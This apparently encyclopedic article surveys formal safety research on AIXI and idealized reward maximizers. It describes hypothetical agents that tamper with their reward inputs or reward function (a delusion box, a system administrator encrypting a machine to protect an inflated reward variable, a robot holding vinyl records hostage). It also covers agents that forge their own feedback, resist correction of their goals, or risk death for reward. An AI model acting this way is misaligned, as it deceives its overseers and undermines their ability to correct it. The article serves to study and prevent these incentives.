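# Safety analyses of AIXI and other idealized reinforcement learners

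## AIXI and the vocabulary of reward tampering

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn about any world a computer program could simulate, and that acts only to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and developed it at length in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculations range over infinitely many programs. Safety researchers study it because it is the clearest available model of an agent that is extremely good at getting reward and pursues nothing else. Many suspect that such an agent would take control of the process that supplies its reward. Since about 2011, researchers have tried to establish in a series of papers under what conditions such an agent would do this, and how to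 design agents that would not.

### Reward as an input

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. In each cycle, an agent performs an action, such as moving a chess piece. The environment then returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle.

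Hutter's 2000 paper models the agent and its environment as machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes a reply on the other. The reply is a single string, which Hutter splits into a "regular part" and a "credit", now called reward. He introduced the split because people would eventually be the environment and would want to dictate to the system what is good and what is wrong. The agent receives the credit on the same tape as the regular part.

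*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a small, computable approximation of AIXI that learned to play tic-tac-toe. In every cycle, the environment sent the agent 21 bits, 18 for the board and 3 for the reward, and the agent learned to predict all 21 by the same method. Whatever produces the reward bits, whether a referee program, a person at a keyboard or a faulty cable, is part of the environment, so the agent has to model it and may be able to influence it.

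Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. In the simplest version, the agent also observes the present state in full. Hutter dropped both assumptions. AIXI chooses each action based on its whole history of actions, observations and rewards, which is why researchers call this approach history-based reinforcement learning. One of the test problems that Veness and colleagues used shows why an agent may need its history. The agent moves along a row of four identical-looking cells, with the reward in the third. Because its observation is the same in every cell, it can only infer where it might be from its past moves and rewards.

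The drawback of this generality is that no history ever occurs twice. An agent that treats each history as a new state cannot learn by averaging over repeated visits to the same state, so it needs another basis for applying past experience to new histories.

### From prior to action

AIXI gets that ground from the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff invented in 1964 for predicting sequences. The prior covers every program that could play the part of the environment, taking in actions and putting out observations and rewards. Before any experience, each program *q* gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. This is the probability that fair coin flips would spell out the program, which for a particular ten-bit program is 1 in 1,024. Every program gets some weight, but short programs get most of it. Program lengths, and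 therefore the prior, depend on the programming language, or universal machine, used to run the programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour.

AIXI then updates the weights from experience. It discards a deterministic program at the program's first wrong prediction. The same method covers random worlds, because weighting deterministic programs is mathematically equivalent to weighting probabilistic environments. By Bayes' rule, a probabilistic environment's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it assigned to what happened. Theorists write ξ (the Greek letter xi, hence the name AIXI) for the weighted mixture of all environments.

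The mixture needs little data to learn. By a bound that Veness and colleagues adapted from Hutter's book, the expected squared errors of its predictions add up to at most *K* ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. For a 13-bit environment, the total is at most about 9, however long the agent lives. The guarantee covers only the actions the agent actually takes.

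To choose an action, AIXI considers each one available and averages over the observations and rewards that might follow. It assumes that it will again pick the best action in the next cycle, and repeats the calculation to the end of the plan. AIXI must also weight rewards by how far away they are. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a common method, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward *s* cycles ahead by γ<sup>*s*</sup>. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 cycles away counts for about 37% of an immediate one; with γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003%. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that theory does not single out a correct value, but the choice matters a good deal. In 2000, Hutter gave the example of a chess player that maximizes only its next reward, which would play very badly because reward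 comes at the end of the game.

Put together, the action in cycle *t* is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, with the cycle as subscript, and *m* is the last cycle the agent plans for. The expression in square brackets is the discounted reward. *U* is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and *q* is a program for the environment. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that output exactly this sequence of observations and rewards when given these actions. Since the early part of the sequence is the agent's real history, the condition also performs Bayesian updating. The alternating sums and maxima represent averaging over outcomes and choosing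 actions, in order of time, and "arg max" picks out the action with the highest resulting value. With γ = 1, this is the one-line definition that Hutter (2012) gave in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI even more briefly as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

In AIXI's expression for choosing actions, the symbol *r* stands for part of the input string, and no term represents the designer's purpose. An action is good exactly to the extent that the programs consistent with the history so far output high values of *r* after it.

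### Two programs, one lamp

Suppose AIXI considers only two environment programs, A, which is 10 bits long, and B, which is 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, which give initial probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The agent faces two levers and plans one cycle ahead. If A is right, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0; if B is right, the rewards are reversed. Pulling left has an expected reward of 8/9 and pulling right 1/9, so AIXI would pull left.

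Before AIXI pulls a lever, a lamp comes on. In each cycle the lamp lights with probability 1/32 under A and 1/2 under B. The observation is 16 times as probable under B, so the odds move from 8 to 1 in favour of A to 2 to 1 in favour of B. The expected reward is now 1/3 for the left lever and 2/3 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right one. A's three-bit advantage in simplicity made it eight times as probable as B at the start, and any evidence that favours B by more than that factor reverses the odds. If A had given the lamp no chance of lighting, seeing it light once would have eliminated A.

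The sizes of the rewards matter as much as the probabilities, so an improbable hypothesis can determine AIXI's action if the reward under it is large enough. If the right lever gave a reward of 10 under B, AIXI would pull it even before the lamp lit, since 10/9 is more than 8/9.

An agent that plans further ahead can gain more reward by gathering information before it acts. In another of Veness and colleagues' test problems, one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. The agent receives a reward of −100 for meeting the tiger, 10 for finding the gold, and −1 each time it listens. Listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. For an agent that has learned these rules, opening a door at once has an expected value of −45. Opening the door that listening favors has an expected value of −6.5 after one listen and about +6.7 after two that agree. An agent that maximizes total reward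 will therefore listen first, with no separate instruction to explore.

### Why study an agent that nobody can build

Evaluating the innermost sum requires determining which programs reproduce AIXI's history and what each outputs next. Some programs run forever without producing another symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a procedure can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but there is no way to tell when they have settled. His 2000 paper also describes a version that limits programs to *l* bits and *t* steps. This version needs on the order of 2<sup>*l*</sup> times *t* steps per cycle, and 2<sup>*l*</sup> exceeds 10<sup>30</sup> when *l* is 100.

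MC-AIXI, the program that Veness and colleagues wrote, departs much further from AIXI. It replaces the set of all programs with a family of simple predictors that look at a limited number of recent bits, and it samples possible futures instead of examining them all. For a version of Pacman with a restricted view, the agent used the latest 96 bits and planned four cycles ahead. It learned Pacman, tic-tac-toe and a three-card poker game without being given the rules, and it matched or beat two other general-purpose learners in every comparison. On the tiger problem, it needed 25,000 cycles of experience and more than ten seconds of computing per decision to play near-optimally. These are toy results by current standards, but they show that AIXI's definition can guide the design of a real program.

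Veness and colleagues prefer to treat AIXI as a standard of optimality that defines the best behaviour when computation is unlimited, much as minimax play is a standard for games. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which does not provide a blueprint for a combustion engine. They see it as a way to bound machine intelligence from above, whereas extrapolation from present systems works only from below. No agent can achieve a higher expected reward than AIXI averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

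AIXI is useful to safety researchers for a slightly different reason. When a real system misbehaves, the cause may be a poor model of the world, a shortage of computing power or a flaw in the objective, and it is often hard to tell which. AIXI has unlimited computing power and considers every computable hypothesis, so proofs about it can isolate the effects of maximizing reward. Ebtekar and Cohen also consider AIXI a suitable model of advanced agents because large neural networks, like AIXI, favour simple explanations. The thermodynamic comparison is weaker here, however, because a limit on ideal performance applies to every real machine, but a weaker agent need not misbehave in the same ways as the ideal one. AIXI also stands outside the world it models, since no computable environment can contain an uncomputable agent.

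As early as 2012, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, rewarded partly for its own battery level and partly by a teacher, and asked how it would behave if let loose in society. He asked whether it would take drugs, which he glossed as "hacking the reward system", and answered "Likely no" because death would make the long-term reward small. He also asked whether it would manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward, but gave no answer.

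### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Hutter's gloss combines several ideas that later writers separated. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) starts by distinguishing the observed reward from the intended reward. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, the intended reward would encourage the task the designer has in mind, and problems arise when the two diverge.

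*Reward hacking* is the broad term for getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up can empty its bag onto the carpet and pick up the same dirt again. The scale in its bag weighs the dirt correctly, but the designer chose the wrong quantity to reward.

*Reward tampering* is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent changes the process that computes or delivers its reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but two squares on the grid hold these values, and the agent can flip their signs by standing on them. An optimal reward maximizer sets both to +1 and gathers everything. If it delivers one diamond and two rocks, the observed reward is 3 and the intended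 reward is −1. Similar tampering may be possible in some versions of *Super Mario*, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to write its own score.

*Wireheading* is an older and looser word. It goes back to experiments like the one James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. They soon did so compulsively and neglected food and sleep. Everitt and colleagues connect the word with tampering with the reward function itself. They classify the use of a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent set its own observations, as tampering with that function's inputs. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), the word covers any manipulation of the process that measures reward, so it is nearly a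 synonym for reward tampering.

The distinction between tampering and other hacking matters because the remedies differ. The robot with the dirt bag needs a better specification, such as a reward for clean floors. In the grid, no choice of values for rocks and diamonds will prevent tampering as long as the agent can reach the squares that store those values and gains by changing them. The designer has to put the reward process out of the agent's reach or build an agent that gains nothing from altering it.

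The border is less firm than the definitions suggest. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a standard description of the environment does not mark certain squares as "the reward function". Someone has to designate them and say which ways of influencing them are illegitimate. In *Super Mario*, a programmer would treat the memory that holds the score as part of the game, while someone training an agent on the game would treat it as part of the reward process. AIXI's formula contains no such designation, so it ranks futures by the same sum of rewards whether the agent earns its reward or rewrites the score.

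## Agents that can alter their inputs, their code or their survival

Whether AIXI would tamper with its reward depends on what it can reach and what it believes about its options. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made a similar argument in a specific setting in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave AIXI and three related agents a device for falsifying observations and worked out which of the four would use it.

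### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, where the agent's task lies, and a *delusion box*, which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. One part of each action affects the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box that takes the true observation and outputs what the agent will see. The box initially runs a program that leaves observations unchanged. It represents any means of interfering with sensors or reward hardware. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world would probably find such a means, because it would have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings.

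All four agents plan as AIXI does. They differ in what counts as utility and in how they weight it over time:

- The **reward-seeking** agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation, a number between 0 and 1. AIXI is an agent of this type.
- The **goal-seeking** agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations meet a fixed condition. Every cycle of delay halves the value.
- The **prediction-seeking** agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
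- The **knowledge-seeking** agent tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its prior by some distant date. An improbable history is one that has ruled out many candidate environments.

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r̄* the average reward it expects from doing the intended task if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *p* per cycle. Doing the intended task is worth at most *p r̄* + (1 − *p*), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*), if not sooner. This threshold is about 67% when *r̄* is 0.5 and about 91% when *r̄* is 0.9. Doing better at the intended task raises the threshold, but as long as *r̄* is below 1, an agent that is confident enough that the box exists will use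 it.

For the goal-seeking agent, the threshold can be far lower. Its goal is a condition on observations, and the box can produce any observations. If a forged sequence would meet the condition in three cycles and honest work would take ten, forgery is worth at least *p* × 2<sup>−3</sup> and honest work is worth 2<sup>−10</sup>. The agent will therefore use the box even if *p*, the probability it gives to the box's existence, is 1 in 100.

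The prediction-seeking agent also ends up using the box, but for a different reason. Learning a complex world takes many wrong predictions, at worst roughly one for each bit of the world's program. Learning only that the world contains a box takes fewer, because all the worlds with a box have more weight together than any one of them. The agent can then set the box to show a fixed pattern and never make another mistake.

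The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from observations it forged itself, except perhaps that the box exists. To rule out more environments, it has to observe what the inner environment really does, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it would not use the box consistently. Their argument applies only to an ideal version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs.

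"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" suggests that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is hard to accept as safety advice because the agent's utility does not include the harm its experiments do to others, so it would run a harmful experiment as readily as a harmless one if both were equally informative. The paper's comparison of four agents is valuable mainly because all four are equally capable planners, and the three that tamper with their inputs have utilities that can be satisfied by observations they produce themselves.

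In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations, so that the agent would gain nothing by blinding its sensors. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that this needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models will fail in simpler ways first, as a person would by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

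The thresholds apply once an agent has found the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that *p* has risen high enough for the argument to hold. They do not show that an agent would explore that far, or that *p* would rise that high before the agent's designers noticed anything.

### Why a deluded agent might still be dangerous

Ring and Orseau argue that the world still matters to an agent that can give itself perfect reward. They make a second change to AIXI's usual setting by placing the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it.

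In Ring and Orseau's simplest case, the reward-seeking agent's code is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action forever and sets the box to show a reward of 0. While its code is intact, the agent uses the box to receive a reward of 1 in every cycle. Its total reward is therefore the number of cycles its code survives, so its best plan is identical to that of a *survival agent*, whose only utility comes from keeping its original code. The reward-seeking agent is well placed to carry out this plan because it can falsify the reward without changing the rest of each observation, so it can still see threats coming. They compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent's ability to reason and take in information is unimpaired.

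The equivalence is exact only for an agent that knows its environment and has these two possible codes, though Ring and Orseau believe it points to something more general. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder problem because they have to replace their whole observations, which blinds them. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because a simpleton learns nothing, but survival alone would not satisfy it.

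### Three ways to value a changed goal

The box changes what an agent sees but not its goal. In a companion paper of the same year, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring considered agents that can rewrite their own code and might therefore stop pursuing their original utility. Their best-known example is the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of maximal utility in exchange for becoming a simpleton. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* notes that a utility maximizer would accept a genuine offer, and that an agent that accepted by mistake would do very badly because it would have lost the ability to act.

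In *Universal agents and utility functions*, a post about giving AIXI a utility function in place of reward, Anja Heinisch explains that whether the bargain is good depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge it. An agent that judges the whole future by the function it will have at the end always accepts. An agent that adds up the utility it will experience in each cycle accepts if the later bliss outweighs the immediate loss.

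*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves theorems about agents that can modify themselves. In the paper's model, each action consists of an ordinary move in the world and a choice of the utility function, or the whole policy, that the agent will use in the next cycle. The agent can make any such change at any time. The model deliberately gives the agent more freedom to modify itself than a real agent could have, because an agent that leaves its goal alone with this much freedom should also do so with less.

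They compare three ways of calculating the value of an action at time *t*:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}\Big]\qquad Q^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Big]\qquad Q^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Big]$$

Here *u<sub>t</sub>* is the utility function the agent has now, *u*<sub>*k*+1</sub> is the one it will have after cycle *k*, and each function scores the history up to cycle *k*. The expectation marked "ig" is calculated as if the agent's current policy will keep choosing the actions however the agent modifies itself. The one marked "re" accounts for the different actions a modified agent will take.

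Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that changes its utility function to "always 1". Suppose that normal play earns an average of 0.5 per cycle by the original function, and that an agent with nothing left to gain from winning would play carelessly and earn 0.1. With γ = 0.9, a steady score is worth ten times its value per cycle, which gives these totals from the next cycle on:

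| Value function | Judges the future by | Expects moves from | Keep the goal | Type the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future utility function | the present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the present utility function | the present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | the present utility function | the modified policy | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command that changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a constant utility of 1 is always optimal for this agent, because it then gets the maximum utility in every cycle. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour. It can foresee that it will play terribly, but it will judge that play by the new function, which assigns a utility of 1 however it plays. At worst, it becomes a survival agent that cares only about remaining in this state.

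The ignorant agent is indifferent between changing itself and staying the same, because it expects to keep playing as before either way. It could therefore damage its own circuits for no reason. AIXI plans the same way, since under its formula, AIXI itself chooses every later action.

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse a harmful self-modification. Suppose it considers installing a policy that would act worse, by its present utility function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so installing this policy has a strictly lower expected utility than keeping the present one. An optimal agent will therefore not install it, and the same argument applies to any policy it does install, and so on for all later cycles. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that does the same thing faster, and the designer does not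 need to add a penalty for self-modification to the goal.

Hibbard had already proved that an agent with this sort of foresight would not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues proved this without the condition. This matters because Hibbard's result also holds for an ignorant agent, which would stay as it is only because the tie-breaking rule favours doing nothing.

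### What a stable goal leaves open

A realistic agent keeps whatever goal it has. If the goal is to maximize the reward in its observations, the agent will not change that goal, but it will still use a delusion box. The chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chess program to make it report wins. Everitt and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover changes to what the agent observes.

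In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) apply the same reasoning to the code that calculates reward. A reward maximizer that foresees the effects of self-modification will protect its desire for high reward but not its reward function, because large numbers from a corrupted function satisfy that desire equally well. To give the agent a reason to protect the function too, a designer has to change the objective so that the agent scores imagined futures with its present reward function, an approach later work calls current-reward-function optimization.

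Keeping its present goal stable can also force an agent to accept a worse outcome, as a small game from the comments on Heinisch's post shows. An agent chooses A or B twice. By its present utility function, AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. Between the two choices, a program will swap the values of AA and AB. An ignorant agent opens with A and expects 10. Its changed self then chooses B, and the result is worth −1 by the original function. A realistic agent foresees this and opens with B, which secures 1 but rules out 10. If it could stop the program, it could choose AA and gain another 9.

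The program in this game might be the designers' attempt to correct a mistake, and the agent would have the same incentive to stop it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist changes to a badly specified utility function. They add that an agent whose utility function is meant to change as it learns about human values will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent has this kind of incentive whenever it regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, but that an agent unsure of its goal may prefer to defer.

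Designers can therefore choose whether an agent takes the effects of self-modification into account. According to Everitt and Hutter, an agent that ignores these effects does not resist corrections to its reward function, but it also makes no effort to keep hackers out or avoid damaging itself. Common learning algorithms may already differ in this respect. Off-policy methods, which assume that future actions will be optimal, usually ignore changes to the agent. On-policy methods, which estimate the value of what the agent actually does, seem to take them into account in at least some settings.

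The theorem about realistic agents also depends on the strong assumption that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do. The agent has this knowledge in the model because the new policy or utility function is part of the action itself. Without it, the chess agent may mistake a string of text that rewrites its goal for an ordinary move, submit it and lose the goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues regard modelling an agent that has to learn such consequences as an important next step.

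### Death as missing probability

An agent can also stop existing, and AIXI's definition implicitly accounts for this, though nobody designed it to. Some of AIXI's candidate programs eventually stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation and reward can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a *semimeasure*. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to receiving nothing more, in which case it cannot act again.

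Martin and colleagues prove that, for AIXI, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Expected reward is a sum over possible futures, and a future with no observations or rewards adds nothing to that sum. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although its design never specifies that value.

Zero is the worst possible reward if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. For example, an agent on a cliff top can stay there and receive 0.4 in every cycle, or jump and die, which counts as a reward of 0 in every later cycle. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying is worth 4 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. If the rewards are shifted down by 1 but death still counts as 0, staying gives −0.6 per cycle, or −6 in total, so the agent jumps.

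| Reward range | Stay | Jump, with death as missing probability | Jump, with death as an explicit state whose reward shifts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −6 | 0 | −10 |

Subtracting a constant from all rewards ordinarily makes no difference to an agent's choices. In the last column, the designer writes death into the model as a state with its own reward, so the subtraction lowers that reward along with the others and the agent stays in both cases. When death is represented as missing probability instead, it has no reward to subtract from, so the subtraction can change the agent's choice.

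Martin and colleagues study how AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment, treats actions that lead to certain, immediate death. They prove that with non-negative rewards, it avoids any such action if some other action has a value above zero, and that with negative rewards, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Even with non-negative rewards, the agent may still risk death for a higher expected reward. For example, an action with a 50% chance of immediate death and a 50% chance of rewards totalling 10 has a value of 5, so the agent would prefer it to a safe action with a value of 4.

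They tentatively suggest that designers could use the negative range as a tripwire. A suicidal agent would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself enough to become a threat. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. Reward tampering would be a further difficulty, because an agent that can hold its reward at 0, the top of the negative range, gains exactly as much from that as from dying. Ebtekar and Cohen later used negative rewards to make their agent cautious, by adding a large one to the outcomes it believes possible.

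The meaning of the missing probability is also debatable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which studies more general utility functions for AIXI, describes death as one interpretation. Before AIXI has any experience, its estimate of this probability reflects how many of its candidate programs stall, which has little to do with actual danger.

The longer AIXI survives, the lower it estimates its risk of death, even if the true risk stays the same. Suppose that AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses that agree on everything except that one adds a 10% chance of death in each cycle. Every cycle AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. Its probability falls from 50% to 26% after ten cycles and to about 0.5% after fifty, even if the dangerous hypothesis is true. Only AIXI's death could be evidence for that hypothesis, and AIXI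 cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the path AIXI actually takes, its estimated chance of death goes to zero whatever the true chance is.

AIXI may believe forever that the paths it avoids are dangerous. If it always stays on the cliff top, it gets no evidence about what happens if it jumps. Ring and Orseau describe a related case in which a survival agent tries an action, finds that its code disappears for one cycle, and eventually never tries the action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

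This also matters for the tripwire, because the proof of suicidal behaviour applies to an agent that already knows which actions are fatal. An AIXI with negative rewards would have to learn this by trying actions that seemed fatal. Each time it survived one, it would consider that action less likely to be fatal and look for another.

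## Where a reward process can be tampered with, and objectives that remove the incentive

Reward usually passes through several components before it reaches an agent, and an agent that can alter any of them may be able to raise its reward without doing its task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions*, Everitt and colleagues examine what a reward maximizer could gain by interfering with each component, then look for objectives under which it would gain nothing. A designer could instead isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences.

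### From the world to the agent

A robot might be given the task of keeping a floor clean. A camera records the floor, and a program called the *implemented reward function* turns the image into a number, which the robot receives as its reward. People may keep improving the program with feedback, for instance by labelling images as clean or dirty.

*Reward function tampering* changes this program or its output. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that finds a variable in the computer's memory that always matches its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the system so nobody can lower the variable.

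An agent can also get a reward function that gives it more reward by interfering with the feedback that trains it. Everitt and Hutter's example is an AI that manages a city and learns what residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon it is submitting approval of everything it does. Everitt and colleagues call this *feedback tampering* and treat it as a form of reward function tampering, since the agent ends up with a different reward function from the one the user intended.

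*Input tampering* gives the program false information without changing the program itself. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. A robot also changes what its camera records whenever it turns around, but this isn't tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it pushes the relation between observations and task-relevant facts outside its intended range. By this definition, a robot that holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of its lens is tampering, even though the camera still records what is in front of it.

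These problems remain when a person, rather than a program, gives the reward. Everitt and Hutter describe a household robot whose owner uses a remote control to reward it. The remote has a fingerprint lock and an encrypted signal. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward.

### Reading an incentive from a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph for working out what an agent has reason to influence. It shows the agent's decisions as squares, its utility as diamonds and everything else as circles. Arrows show which variables can directly affect which others, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. With brackets in place of the shapes,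 the diagram looks like this:

```
[posts] ---> (opinion) ---> <clicks>
   |                            ^
   +----------------------------+
```

The posts affect clicks directly, because some posts suit the user better than others. They also affect clicks indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. To isolate the indirect effect, we can imagine the system showing its usual apolitical post to a user who already has the opinions a political post would have produced. If the chance of a click is 30% with the user's present opinions and 50% with the altered ones, the system could gain by changing the user's mind. Everitt, Carey and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*.

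The system can have such an incentive on a variable only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through that variable to the utility. Here the chain runs from posts through opinion to clicks. If the designer instead scored each post by a forecast of clicks based on the user's earlier opinions, this would break the chain, because the decision cannot affect those opinions. The posts might still change the user's mind, but the system would gain nothing by it.

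A chain is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state has no reason to tamper with it, even though the chain is there. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that no rule based on the graph alone can improve on this one. Their proof covers diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can represent the choice of a whole policy.

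If a variable affects the utility only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing it only by making it more informative. For example, an agent that uses a thermometer only to decide when to turn on the heating has reason to clean the thermometer, but not to forge its reading.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

In a diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, one chain runs from the agent's action through the state of the world to its reward, as the designer intends. If the agent can affect its reward function, a second chain runs from the action through the future reward function to the reward.

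Everitt and colleagues study this in a fuller version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. On two squares, the agent can tamper with the reward values, which wrongly start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user on another square will correct both values if the agent passes, but the agent can walk around the user. An ordinary reward maximizer still sets both values to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

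The first remedy, *current-reward-function optimization*, changes one subscript in the agent's objective:

$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\text{current function: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here *k* is the present time step, *m* is the last one, *S<sub>t</sub>* is the state at time *t*, and Θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward function's settings at time *t*. The ordinary agent predicts the scores that future reward functions will give, while the modified agent predicts future states and scores them with its current reward function. Its next action comes too late to change that function, so the chain through future reward functions disappears. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code.

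This remedy requires an agent that keeps its predictions separate from its evaluations. Many practical algorithms are *model-free*, meaning they estimate future reward without an explicit model of the world. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter saw no way to apply the remedy to such algorithms and left the question open.

The agent's objective also changes whenever its reward function does. It might push rocks into the goal area, have its reward function corrected, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. As with the self-modifying agents studied in 2016, how it responds to the possibility of such changes depends on whether it plans for them.

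An agent that plans for changes to its reward function acts so that its later actions will serve its present function. In the grid, it avoids the user and the two value squares, and collects rocks. If it delivers two rocks, it scores 2 by its own function and −2 by the designer's. An ordinary reward maximizer, which does tamper with its function, scores −1 by the designer's function if it delivers two rocks and a diamond, so it does less damage here than the agent that avoids tampering.

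An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, seek the user's correction, or touch the value squares. Because the user stands on its direct route, it receives the correction anyway and collects the diamond. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go on collecting rocks.

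Each missing arrow in the diagrams is also an assumption that these results depend on. One assumption is that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If others can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For agents that plan ahead, another assumption is that the function carries no information about the world. Otherwise such an agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

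Everitt and Hutter point out a further gap in the version that ignores changes. The agent does not resist correction, but if it builds helper agents to pursue its goal, correcting its reward function will not correct theirs, and some of them may be impossible to correct.

### Learning what the user intended

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them, so Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that expect to learn more about their goal but cannot influence which goal they end up with.

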